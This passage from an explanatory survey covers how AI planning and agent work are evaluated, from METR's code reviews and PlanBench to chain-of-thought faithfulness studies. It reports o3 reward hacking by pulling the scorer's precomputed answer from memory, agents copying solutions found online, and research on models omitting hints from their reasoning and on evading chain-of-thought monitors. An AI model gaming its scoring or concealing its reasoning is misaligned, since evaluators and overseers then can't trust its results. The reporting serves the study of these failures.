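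All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the drop may be larger or smaller in other fields or with newer systems. For most measures, an idea's rating beforehand was also only weakly related to its rating afterward, and for excitement ratings of AI ideas the relation was moderately negative.

### Code that passes its tests

Even in software, where an automatic test either passes or fails, code that passes may not be usable. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, compared such tests with a full review. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, it passed the tests that the original programmers had written. METR staff then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks and found that none of the 15 could be used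 as it was, including the four that had passed the tests.

All four of the agent's solutions that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix code that had passed, while the original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. The agent had done useful work, but passing the tests was only part of the goal.

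Four reviewed successes is a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't run the projects. METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses in a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 real software problems. Four active maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

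The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 of the problems, they found only one problem where a good solution had failed.

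Human programmers normally respond to reviewers, but the agents had one attempt each and couldn't. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems, so the study is about what a test score means and doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In METR's 2025 experiment, the agents couldn't see the tests, but in several runs they found the original programmer's solution online. METR excluded those runs.

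*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, another report that METR published in 2025, describes a more elaborate case. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. The scoring software had already worked out the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program searched the software's memory for that answer and returned it.

o3 had found a valid plan for the wrong goal. The task's writers wanted a fast method of calculation, but the scoring software checked only for a correct answer in a short time, which the program delivered. A stricter test can close this gap if its designers anticipate it. METR now searches the records of test runs for such tricks, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

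### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A flawed test can also make a system look worse than it is. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. A simulator checked every move. The models solved small puzzles, but above a certain size their success rate fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit.

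Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had got out of hand, but two of its objections deserved an answer.

The first was about output limits. The models had to write out every move, and the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk. If a move takes ten tokens, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that some of the models could use. A model with that limit could not have passed, however well it understood the puzzle. Lawsen also reported that several models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, though this is much easier in one respect, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

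The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had counted the models' failures on these unsolvable versions as failures of reasoning.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments later that year in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when tested only on puzzles that had a solution. But they still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution a few moves at a time. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by the same estimate, so the output limit can't explain those failures.

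The critics were therefore right about the river crossings but only partly right about the Tower of Hanoi. The failure on the Tower of Hanoi may have come more from the long execution than from the choice of method, since Meyerson and colleagues later completed a 20-disk puzzle with a small model by handling each move in a separate call and putting it to a vote.

### What a sound outcome test needs

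The river-crossing error was avoidable, because test designers can make sure that a problem has a solution before using it. Zhang and colleagues did so by starting from the solution. Debnath and colleagues ran a search program on 200 blocks-world problems and kept the 126 that it solved within a fixed limit. They didn't call the others unsolvable, since running out of time doesn't prove that a problem has no solution. Keeping only the solved problems tends to remove the hardest ones from the test.

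The answer key also needs checking. DeepPlanning scores shopping tasks by comparing the agent's cart with a reference cart. Judging by resemblance is fair here as long as only one cart is correct, but some of the reference carts were wrong. After Qwen corrected them and updated several tasks in March 2026, the share of shopping tasks GPT-5.2 got fully right rose from 54.2% to 61.4%, while GPT-5's share fell from 44.2% to 42.1%.

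A system tuned on the test problems may work only on those problems. Paul and colleagues used 60 travel tasks to improve their harness, then tested it on 120 that included the same 60, so their headline figure of 64.4% mixes familiar and new tasks. The gain carried over to the 60 new tasks, where the share of plans with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6%. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses separate DeepPlanning tasks for development and testing, with 48 for the first and 72 for the second.

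The same paper measured how much scores vary by chance. It averaged four runs of each system, using small models, and still treated any difference of less than 3.5 points as noise. The average for an unchanged system could also shift by up to five points from one night to another. A two-point win on a single run is therefore very little evidence that a new method is better.

Finally, evaluators need a baseline to compare a score with. Without the 47 human-written changes, METR's readers might have assumed that good code gets a 100% acceptance rate. Evaluators also have to read the records of individual runs, including failed ones, because a total score doesn't show whether an answer was copied or a puzzle had no solution.

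### When results come late or can't be checked

One way to judge research plans by their results is to get those results sooner. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), language models proposed AI experiments and wrote the code to run them. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each produced 50 ideas. A large share ran successfully, and the best idea from each model beat the original method. Picking the best of 50 overstates how well a model usually does, but every idea got a measured result instead of an opinion. This approach works only when a computer can run the whole experiment, which rules out most medicine and nearly all public policy.

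Si and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to train a model on the results of past research so that it can predict whether a new idea will work. This still means judging an idea before it has been tested, but researchers can at least check how often the model's earlier predictions came true.

Researchers can also compare AI-generated ideas with the work other scientists later do. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) cites a study called HindSight that did this, and the ideas a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. That could mean the ratings were poor, but an idea nobody else has had would also fail to match, so later research is an imperfect test.

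Some goals, such as planning a trip that the traveler would enjoy, have no objective test. *Trip+* (2026) uses code to check whether a travel plan is possible and meets the firm requirements. To score the traveler's experience, it has four language models from different companies rate the plan from that traveler's point of view, then takes the median. People checked the models' reasons in 50 cases. Using several models limits the effect of one model's odd preferences, but it can't remove a preference they all share, such as a liking for well-written itineraries.

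A program can check that a wedding plan uses a hall that is free and keeps costs within the budget, but a person has to judge the rest. Even holding the wedding doesn't fully show how good the plan was, because the couple can't repeat it with a different plan, and nobody can tell how much of a good party was due to the weather.

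## Can language models solve formal planning problems?

Software can check whether a blocks-world plan is valid, so researchers can measure exactly how often a language model solves formal planning problems. In 2023, the best models failed to solve most problems with five blocks or fewer. By 2026, one model solved slightly more problems than planning programs that had won the field's main competition.

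### PlanBench and its disguised problems

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) tried to separate planning from recall of training text in *PlanBench*, which uses blocks-world and delivery problems. A program generates the problems, and a validator checks the answers.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, found a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. When asked what state a sequence of actions would produce, it was right 31.8% of the time. Its accuracy was higher, at 76.8%, when the prompt already contained a plan for the same problem with its goal facts in a different order.

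PlanBench also contains *obfuscated tasks*, which keep the structure of a problem but replace its meaningful names. One version uses random strings. Another, Mystery Blocksworld, uses misleading words, so that a block "craves" the block beneath it. In PlanBench, each move of a block takes two actions, and the three-move solution to Sussman's problem looks like this:

| Original | Mystery version |
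|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Put down C | Succumb C |
| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The new names make no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3%. Later models improved only on the original problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of those but 0.8% of the disguised "Mystery" versions. In an example from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model given the disguised vocabulary used the ordinary blocks-world actions instead, which weren't available in the problem.

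Debnath and colleagues changed the names gradually, using the same 40 blocks-world problems each time. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same, so the wording alone made the problems harder for the model. Forty problems are too few to measure the drop precisely, but this model clearly kept some of its ability without familiar words.

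### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who helped create PlanBench, concluded that language models don't plan. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) calls what they do "universal approximate retrieval", meaning they produce text resembling the plans in their training data. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the case in more detail.

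The researchers divided planning into having the relevant knowledge, such as which actions exist and which recipes people normally follow, and assembling it into a plan whose parts don't interfere with each other. Language models contain a great deal of this knowledge, which is enough to write a wedding plan that nobody will carry out. Sussman's three-block problem also requires assembling it. The researchers supported this distinction by reporting that models produced working plans more often when the problems were simplified so that actions no longer interacted.

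Kambhampati and colleagues also argued from computing time. A search program takes longer on a harder problem, but a language model takes the same time to produce the next token however hard the question is, so they inferred that it can't be reasoning in any principled way. A model can, however, write more tokens before it answers. They replied that prompting or training a model to write out steps changes the original question. This reply is weaker against reasoning models, which produce the steps themselves and write more of them when a problem is hard.

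They also doubted that models could correct their own plans. In their tests on graph coloring, where neighboring points must have different colors, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it criticized its own answers, it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and ended with a wrong one.

Their proposed remedy, *LLM-Modulo*, leaves the checking to other programs:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
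2. A validator and any other critics check it.
3. If they find a fault, a controller turns their objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback, success rose to 82% on blocks-world problems and 70% on delivery problems, but reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld. The validator ensures that any plan the system returns is valid for the given description, but it can't help much if the model rarely generates anything close to a solution.

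### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly et al., 2024), by a team that again included Kambhampati, compared it with Fast Downward, a classical planner.

| Problems | o1-preview solved | o1-preview, average time | Fast Downward solved | Fast Downward, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
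| Blocks world | 97.8% | 40 seconds | 100% | 0.12 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% | 83 seconds | 100% | 0.12 seconds |
| Blocks world, random names | 37.3% | 111 seconds | 100% | 0.12 seconds |
| Delivery | 94% | 84 seconds | 100% | 0.13 seconds |
| Delivery, random names | 52% | 167 seconds | 100% | 0.13 seconds |

No earlier model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. The team described o1 as an approximate reasoner, unlike earlier models, which it considered approximate retrievers.

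But the new ability was limited. On 110 blocks-world problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. The researchers also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a goal that contradicted the others. The model recognized 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. It also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible when they used random names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), an earlier note on these experiments, described the gains as neither general nor robust.

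### Language models against competition winners

In 2026, Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's blocks-world problems have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A validator checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA, a common baseline.

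Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. The table shows the number solved out of 45 in each domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
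| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting a floor with robots) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (moving passengers by elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
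| Transport (delivering packages by truck) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's narrow lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on which domains the test includes. Each system led in four of the eight domains, and the planner would have led by 211 to 201 without Childsnack. The language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same few actions many times. In Rovers, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as the planner.

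Chance also affects the scores. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, although the random names gave it no extra help. An overall lead of 11 tasks is therefore best treated as a tie. Still, matching planners that specialists have refined for years is remarkable for a program that writes out its plan as text.

GPT models improved quickly at these tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both appeared in 2025, and Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement between them likely came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

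Models also differed in how much they relied on familiar names. When the names were random, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

Random names don't always hide a problem's identity. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognized four domains through the disguise. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the structure of a grid with objects to push. This could have let it use methods from its training text. The other recognized domains were Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport, and across these four its total fell from 104 to 97. In the four domains it never named, it fell from 141 to 134. If recognition explained the performance, the unrecognized domains should have suffered much more. (A model could still recognize a domain without writing its name.)

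These results remove the main evidence for the claim that language models only retrieve plans. The tasks were new, and few of Gemini's successes depended on familiar words. The results don't rule out a weaker version of the claim, that models retrieve a general method and apply it to new cases. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the standard method of first putting all the blocks on the table. It still had to apply the method without a mistake, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

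The language models used far more computing resources than the classical planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. The companies behind the other models don't publish comparable figures, but Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, so its performance on those tasks held up partly because of extra computation.

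### A study with the opposite verdict

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) found little evidence that prompting methods or agent software make language models competent planners. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 tasks they wrote in ordinary English, each with a hidden PDDL version for checking the answers. Ten of the tasks were impossible.

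Each model worked in two ways. Offline, it had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. Online, it acted as an agent that could inspect or change the current state, one call at a time. The attempt ended if the model chose an impossible action.

| Result | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| System with that rate | GPT-4o with chain-of-thought | GPT-4o with ReAct |
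| Impossible tasks recognized, all systems | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

The choice of models explains most of the disagreement with Corrêa and colleagues. None of the four is a reasoning model, because the researchers wanted to test prompting methods designed for models that don't already reason at length. The studies broadly agree on non-reasoning models, since Corrêa and colleagues also got poor results from them, including from GPT-4.1, which is newer than all four.

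The tasks were mostly easier, so their difficulty can't explain the lower opinion of the models. No task needed more than 63 actions, and no blocks-world task needed more than 14. GPT-4o's 77.5% therefore shows less planning ability than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 68% (245 of 360) on the competition tasks.

GPT-4o's best success rate fell by almost half in the online setting, where it had to act step by step. The online task was no harder in principle, since an agent could have read the whole description with four calls, written a complete plan and then carried it out. But the agents usually acted on unchecked assumptions. They inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about five out of six failures ended with an impossible action. The setup matters here because letting such actions fail harmlessly, as many real tools do, would have given the agents a chance to recover.

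Corrêa and colleagues didn't test online agents or impossible tasks, so their results don't contradict these findings. Reasoning models may do better at both, but o1-preview scored 27% on impossible problems, which suggests that a model can be good at finding plans and still often fail to recognize when none exists.

The choice of prompting method affected success less than the choice of model. Offline success rates ranged from 17% to 61% across the four models, averaged over methods, and from 28% to 48% across the six methods, averaged over models. Tree of Thoughts, which has a model explore and rate several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three of the four models. With 40 solvable tasks, the study could distinguish only very large differences from chance, so some methods may help more than the results suggest.

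### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, suggest why a model might find plans but fail to recognize impossible tasks. They tested models from three open-weight families (models anyone can download) on 1,040 questions of eight types. Some questions concern one step or a given sequence of steps, such as whether the truck in the Paris delivery can load the package now. Others concern everything that could happen from the current state, such as which facts can never become true. A question might also ask for a *landmark*, a fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan. If trucks are the only transport, "the package is in a truck" is a landmark for getting it to London.

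The researchers asked whether a single planning ability could account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing. With one ability, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = σ(θ − *b*),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If θ equals *b*, the probability is one half. With two abilities that can't replace each other, the formula becomes

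*P* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

If the first factor is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, the model answers correctly 9% of the time, and perfecting the first ability would raise this only to 10%.

The two-ability formula fitted the answers best after a penalty for its extra complexity. It also predicted held-back answers slightly better, with 86.1% accuracy compared with 84.7% for a single ability. The researchers call the first ability *operational reasoning*, which covers whether actions are possible and what they change. The second, *structural enumeration*, covers what can be reached and what every plan must include. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration.

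The format of the question affected the second ability most. Models were right about 3% of the time when asked to name an action that could never become possible. They were right about 63% of the time when asked for a yes or no answer, but guessing would give about 50%.

In a further experiment, the researchers supplied a complete list of reachable states, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on questions about reachable facts from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem into code incorrectly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use such a list but can't reliably produce one. However, listing the states can't be the whole difficulty, because the list didn't help with landmarks (53.8% without it, 52.3% with it) and raised the score for unreachable actions only from 6.9% to 10.0%.

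This division fits the failures on impossible tasks. A model needs to find only one route to the goal to produce a plan, but it has to rule out every route to show that a task is impossible. Still, the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues didn't test leading commercial models, so the second ability may not stay flat in larger systems.

### When the model writes part of the planner

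A language model can translate a planning problem into a formal language and leave the planning to a classical planner. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models at Filuta AI, a planning company, on translating video-game testers' informal goals into PDDL, a formal planning language. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate at 96%. The planner can then guarantee a valid plan for the translated goal, but if the translation is wrong, it will solve the wrong problem.

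A language model can also write the heuristic that guides a planner's search. A *heuristic* estimates how far a state is from the goal, so that the planner can try promising states first. Researchers have spent decades designing good ones. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristic programs and kept those that solved more problems or solved them faster. On eight domains not used in development, the best resulting program solved more tasks than the strongest hand-designed heuristic in the comparison. The program works on any planning domain, and the planner can run it without the language model.

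This approach has also produced results on optimal planning, where the plan must be as short as possible. Corrêa and colleagues did not address that problem, noting that classical planners still had a decisive advantage. Language models often find the shortest plans for small tasks. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 83% of the successful offline plans were as short as possible. But a model that writes out a plan can't guarantee that no shorter one exists.

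Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, obtained that guarantee by having a model prove that its heuristic never overestimates the number of actions remaining. Their planner uses a standard search method called A\*, which adds the number of actions taken to reach each state to the heuristic's estimate of the number remaining, then continues from the state with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the first plan A\* returns is a shortest one. Suppose A\* is about to return a nine-action plan although an eight-action plan exists. Some state on the shorter plan is still waiting to be explored, with a total of at most eight, so A\* would have continued from that state first.

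To show that a heuristic *h* never overestimates, it is enough to prove two facts:

- *h* = 0 in every state where the goal holds.
- *h*(*s*) ≤ 1 + *h*(*s*′) whenever one action leads from state *s* to state *s*′.

Each action can then lower the estimate by at most 1. The estimate is 0 at the end of a plan, so it can't be greater than *n* at the start of a plan with *n* actions.

The model's heuristic for the elevator domain was 2*W* + *R* + *F*. *W* is the number of waiting passengers, who still have to get on and off, and *R* is the number already riding, who only have to get off. *F* is the number of other floors where the elevator must stop. Suppose the elevator is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 3 to floor 5, and another wants to go from 5 to 3. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan has seven actions, because the elevator has to visit one of the floors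 twice, so the estimate is one too low, but a heuristic is allowed to underestimate.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex harness, wrote the heuristics and their proofs for 13 domains. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified all the proofs. Developing one heuristic took about 70 minutes and cost $17.30 on average. With five minutes per task, the planner found shortest plans for 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, the leading optimal planner, found them for 272.

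Over half of the gain came from the Spanner domain, where the new planner solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Scorpion did better in five of the 13 domains. The researchers ran the development process only once per domain, so it's unclear how much the heuristics would vary between runs. Three of the domains were new and unpublished, which rules out recall of public solutions. In those three, the new planner solved 67 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

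In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path and collects tools that can each tighten only one nut. GPT-5.6 Sol's heuristic rejects any state in which the tools in hand and those still ahead are too few for the remaining nuts. This rule correctly determines that the goal is unreachable, and the smaller models in the study by Huang and colleagues failed on questions of this kind. The comparison isn't direct, since GPT-5.6 Sol could test about ten versions per domain and get feedback from Lean. But the heuristic shows that a language model with suitable tools can produce sound reasoning about what is reachable.

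The language model does a different share of the planning in each of these systems. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, it chose every action. In LLM-Modulo, it also proposes the plan, but the validator guarantees that the plan is correct. In Balyo and colleagues' system, it only states the goal, and the classical planner finds the plan. GPT-5.6 Sol chose no actions for the test tasks, and the search ran without it. Its role was that of a person designing a hierarchical task network, who works out what matters in a domain and leaves a program to handle each case.

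## Does a model's written plan show how it reaches its result?

When Codex writes a task plan with its *update_plan* tool, the plan becomes more text in the prompt, and the model may not follow it. On the concert website, an agent could list "write tests and run them" as its third step, skip the tests and still produce a working filter. Even if it ran the tests, the plan might not reveal how the model chose its actions, because a neural network computes each word of the plan and the words may not describe that computation.

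The plan a model writes, the actions it takes and the computation inside it can therefore all differ. Researchers can compare the plan with the actions by reading the record of a run. To compare the plan with the computation, they have to experiment on the text or look inside the network.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models choose one of four planning modes before starting a task:

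- *Predefined*: the model writes the whole plan first and never changes it.
- *Sequential*: the model carries out one step, reads the result and revises the remaining steps.
- *Hierarchical*: a main agent divides the task into subgoals and hands them to other agents.
- *Search*: the model writes up to four alternative plans and tries each one separately, and an automated judge picks the most promising attempt.

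In the first test, the model wrote a plan in its chosen mode, and an ordinary ReAct loop then worked on the task with the plan in its prompt. A program compared the plan with the record of the run and counted the plan as followed if every step the program could check appeared in the right order, even with other actions in between.

Agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on simulated household tasks, software repairs and one set of website tasks, and in 42% to 68% of runs on a second set of website tasks. They were least likely to follow long plans. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more.

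Part of this decline comes from the strict scoring, since a longer plan gives the agent more chances to miss a step. The program's verdicts are also rough. Two people who checked 100 runs had an agreement score of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Leaving a plan can also be the right decision, as when an agent that planned to search three cabinets for a mug finds one on the table.

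The second test used software to enforce each mode. In sequential mode, for instance, the software prompts the model for a revised plan after every step. The table shows the success rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the household tasks (the ALFWorld benchmark) and on SWE-bench Verified.

| Setup | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a written plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
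| ReAct with a written plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Software enforces the mode the model chose | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Software enforces the best single mode on every task | 91.8% (search) | 44.2% (hierarchical) |

Oota and colleagues emphasize that success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Those gains come from using the best mode for every task, regardless of what the model had chosen. When the software enforced the model's own choice, success rose to 72.1% and 41.5%.

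Search mode makes several attempts at each task, but this explains only a small part of its lead on ALFWorld. When the plain ReAct agent made three attempts and the same judge picked one, its success rate was 52.6%. Hierarchical mode, which doesn't run competing attempts, reached 84.0%.

The models' choices of mode contributed little to their success. The researchers calculated each model's expected success rate if its choices were shuffled among the tasks. The original choices did not do reliably better than shuffled ones in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. On ALFWorld, shuffling slightly raised DeepSeek's expected success rate, to 74.5%.

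A plan's apparent quality was also a poor predictor of its success. Another language model rated the plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's plans for the ReAct loop averaged 2.84 and succeeded 48% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. The software that carried out the plans affected the results more than the plans' rated quality did, so the engineers who wrote that software deserve much of the credit for the gains.

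### Solving mazes with irrelevant reasoning

An agent that follows its plan exactly may still have reached its decisions in some other way. This is hard to test in a commercial reasoning model, which can write dozens of pages of ambiguous prose before it answers. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models whose reasoning a program could check line by line. The team included Kambhampati and Kaya Stechly, who also worked on the earlier tests of o1.

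The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The researchers solved each maze with A\*, the search method that LeanPlan also uses, and recorded every operation. A line such as "create 3 4 c5 c9" means that the search has added the cell (3, 4) to its list of candidates, reaching it takes 5 steps, and the goal is an estimated 9 steps further on. A "close" line means that the search has finished with a cell. The researchers also wrote a validator that rejects a record if, for example, the recorded search enters a wall or closes a cell that was never on the list.

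They then trained three versions of a model with about 380 million parameters, each on 500,000 mazes. The first was trained only on mazes and correct paths. The second was also trained on the search record for each maze, and learned to write such a record before giving its path. For the third, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with one from a different maze.

| Training text | Mazes solved | Valid search records among correct answers |
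|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | No records |
| Correct records and paths | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled records and paths | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on shuffled records solved slightly more mazes than the one trained on correct records, although none of the records it produced was a valid search of the maze it was solving. Its advantage was larger when the researchers trained both versions on open, cave-like mazes, where it solved 89.1% and the model trained on correct records solved 56.2%.

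The records still helped, because the model that wrote none solved only 10% of the mazes. The researchers suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. In a smaller experiment, shuffling a few of the records lowered accuracy, but shuffling all of them restored it. The records may also help because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it commits to a path. Or the network could be using the tokens in a way nobody has decoded, since the validator shows only that the text isn't a correct A\* search.

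Further training weakened the link between text and answer in one of the models. The researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths regardless of the records, similar to how developers train many reasoning models. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on correct records improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while its share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The length of the reasoning was also an unreliable sign of effort. On the type of maze it was trained on, one model wrote longer records for mazes that took A\* longer to solve (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect), but on an unfamiliar type the correlation was 0.02. *Position* (2025), from the same group, argues against calling such text "thinking".

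The experiment shows that a correct answer after orderly reasoning isn't evidence that the reasoning produced the answer. It doesn't show that the reasoning of commercial models is irrelevant to their answers, because these models were tiny and learned from deliberately mismatched examples. The team did find largely similar results when it retrained Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

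A model's explanation can be wrong even for a simple sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school and found in many training texts. The network had learned to add and to explain addition separately, so its explanation didn't have to match its method.

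Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the options, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. In the other cases, the written reasoning may still have affected the answer, but a reader could not have learned from it that the hint did too.

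Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind responded to such findings in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), arguing that a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. They distinguished reasoning text that justifies an answer from reasoning text that the model needs to compute one. When they made the hints harder to use, so that the model had to work through several steps, those steps appeared in the text.

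One reason to expect this is that a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it outputs a token. For a longer calculation, it has to rely on text it has already written. The problem about duck eggs needed only one or two intermediate results, but a plan with hundreds of block moves needs far more.

The maze experiment limits this argument because it shows that a model can depend on the text even when a person can't read the actual computation from it. Researchers can test whether the content matters by changing it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake before it gave its answer. The answer often changed on some tasks and rarely changed on others, so whether a model depends on its written reasoning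 has to be tested task by task.

### How probing and intervention work

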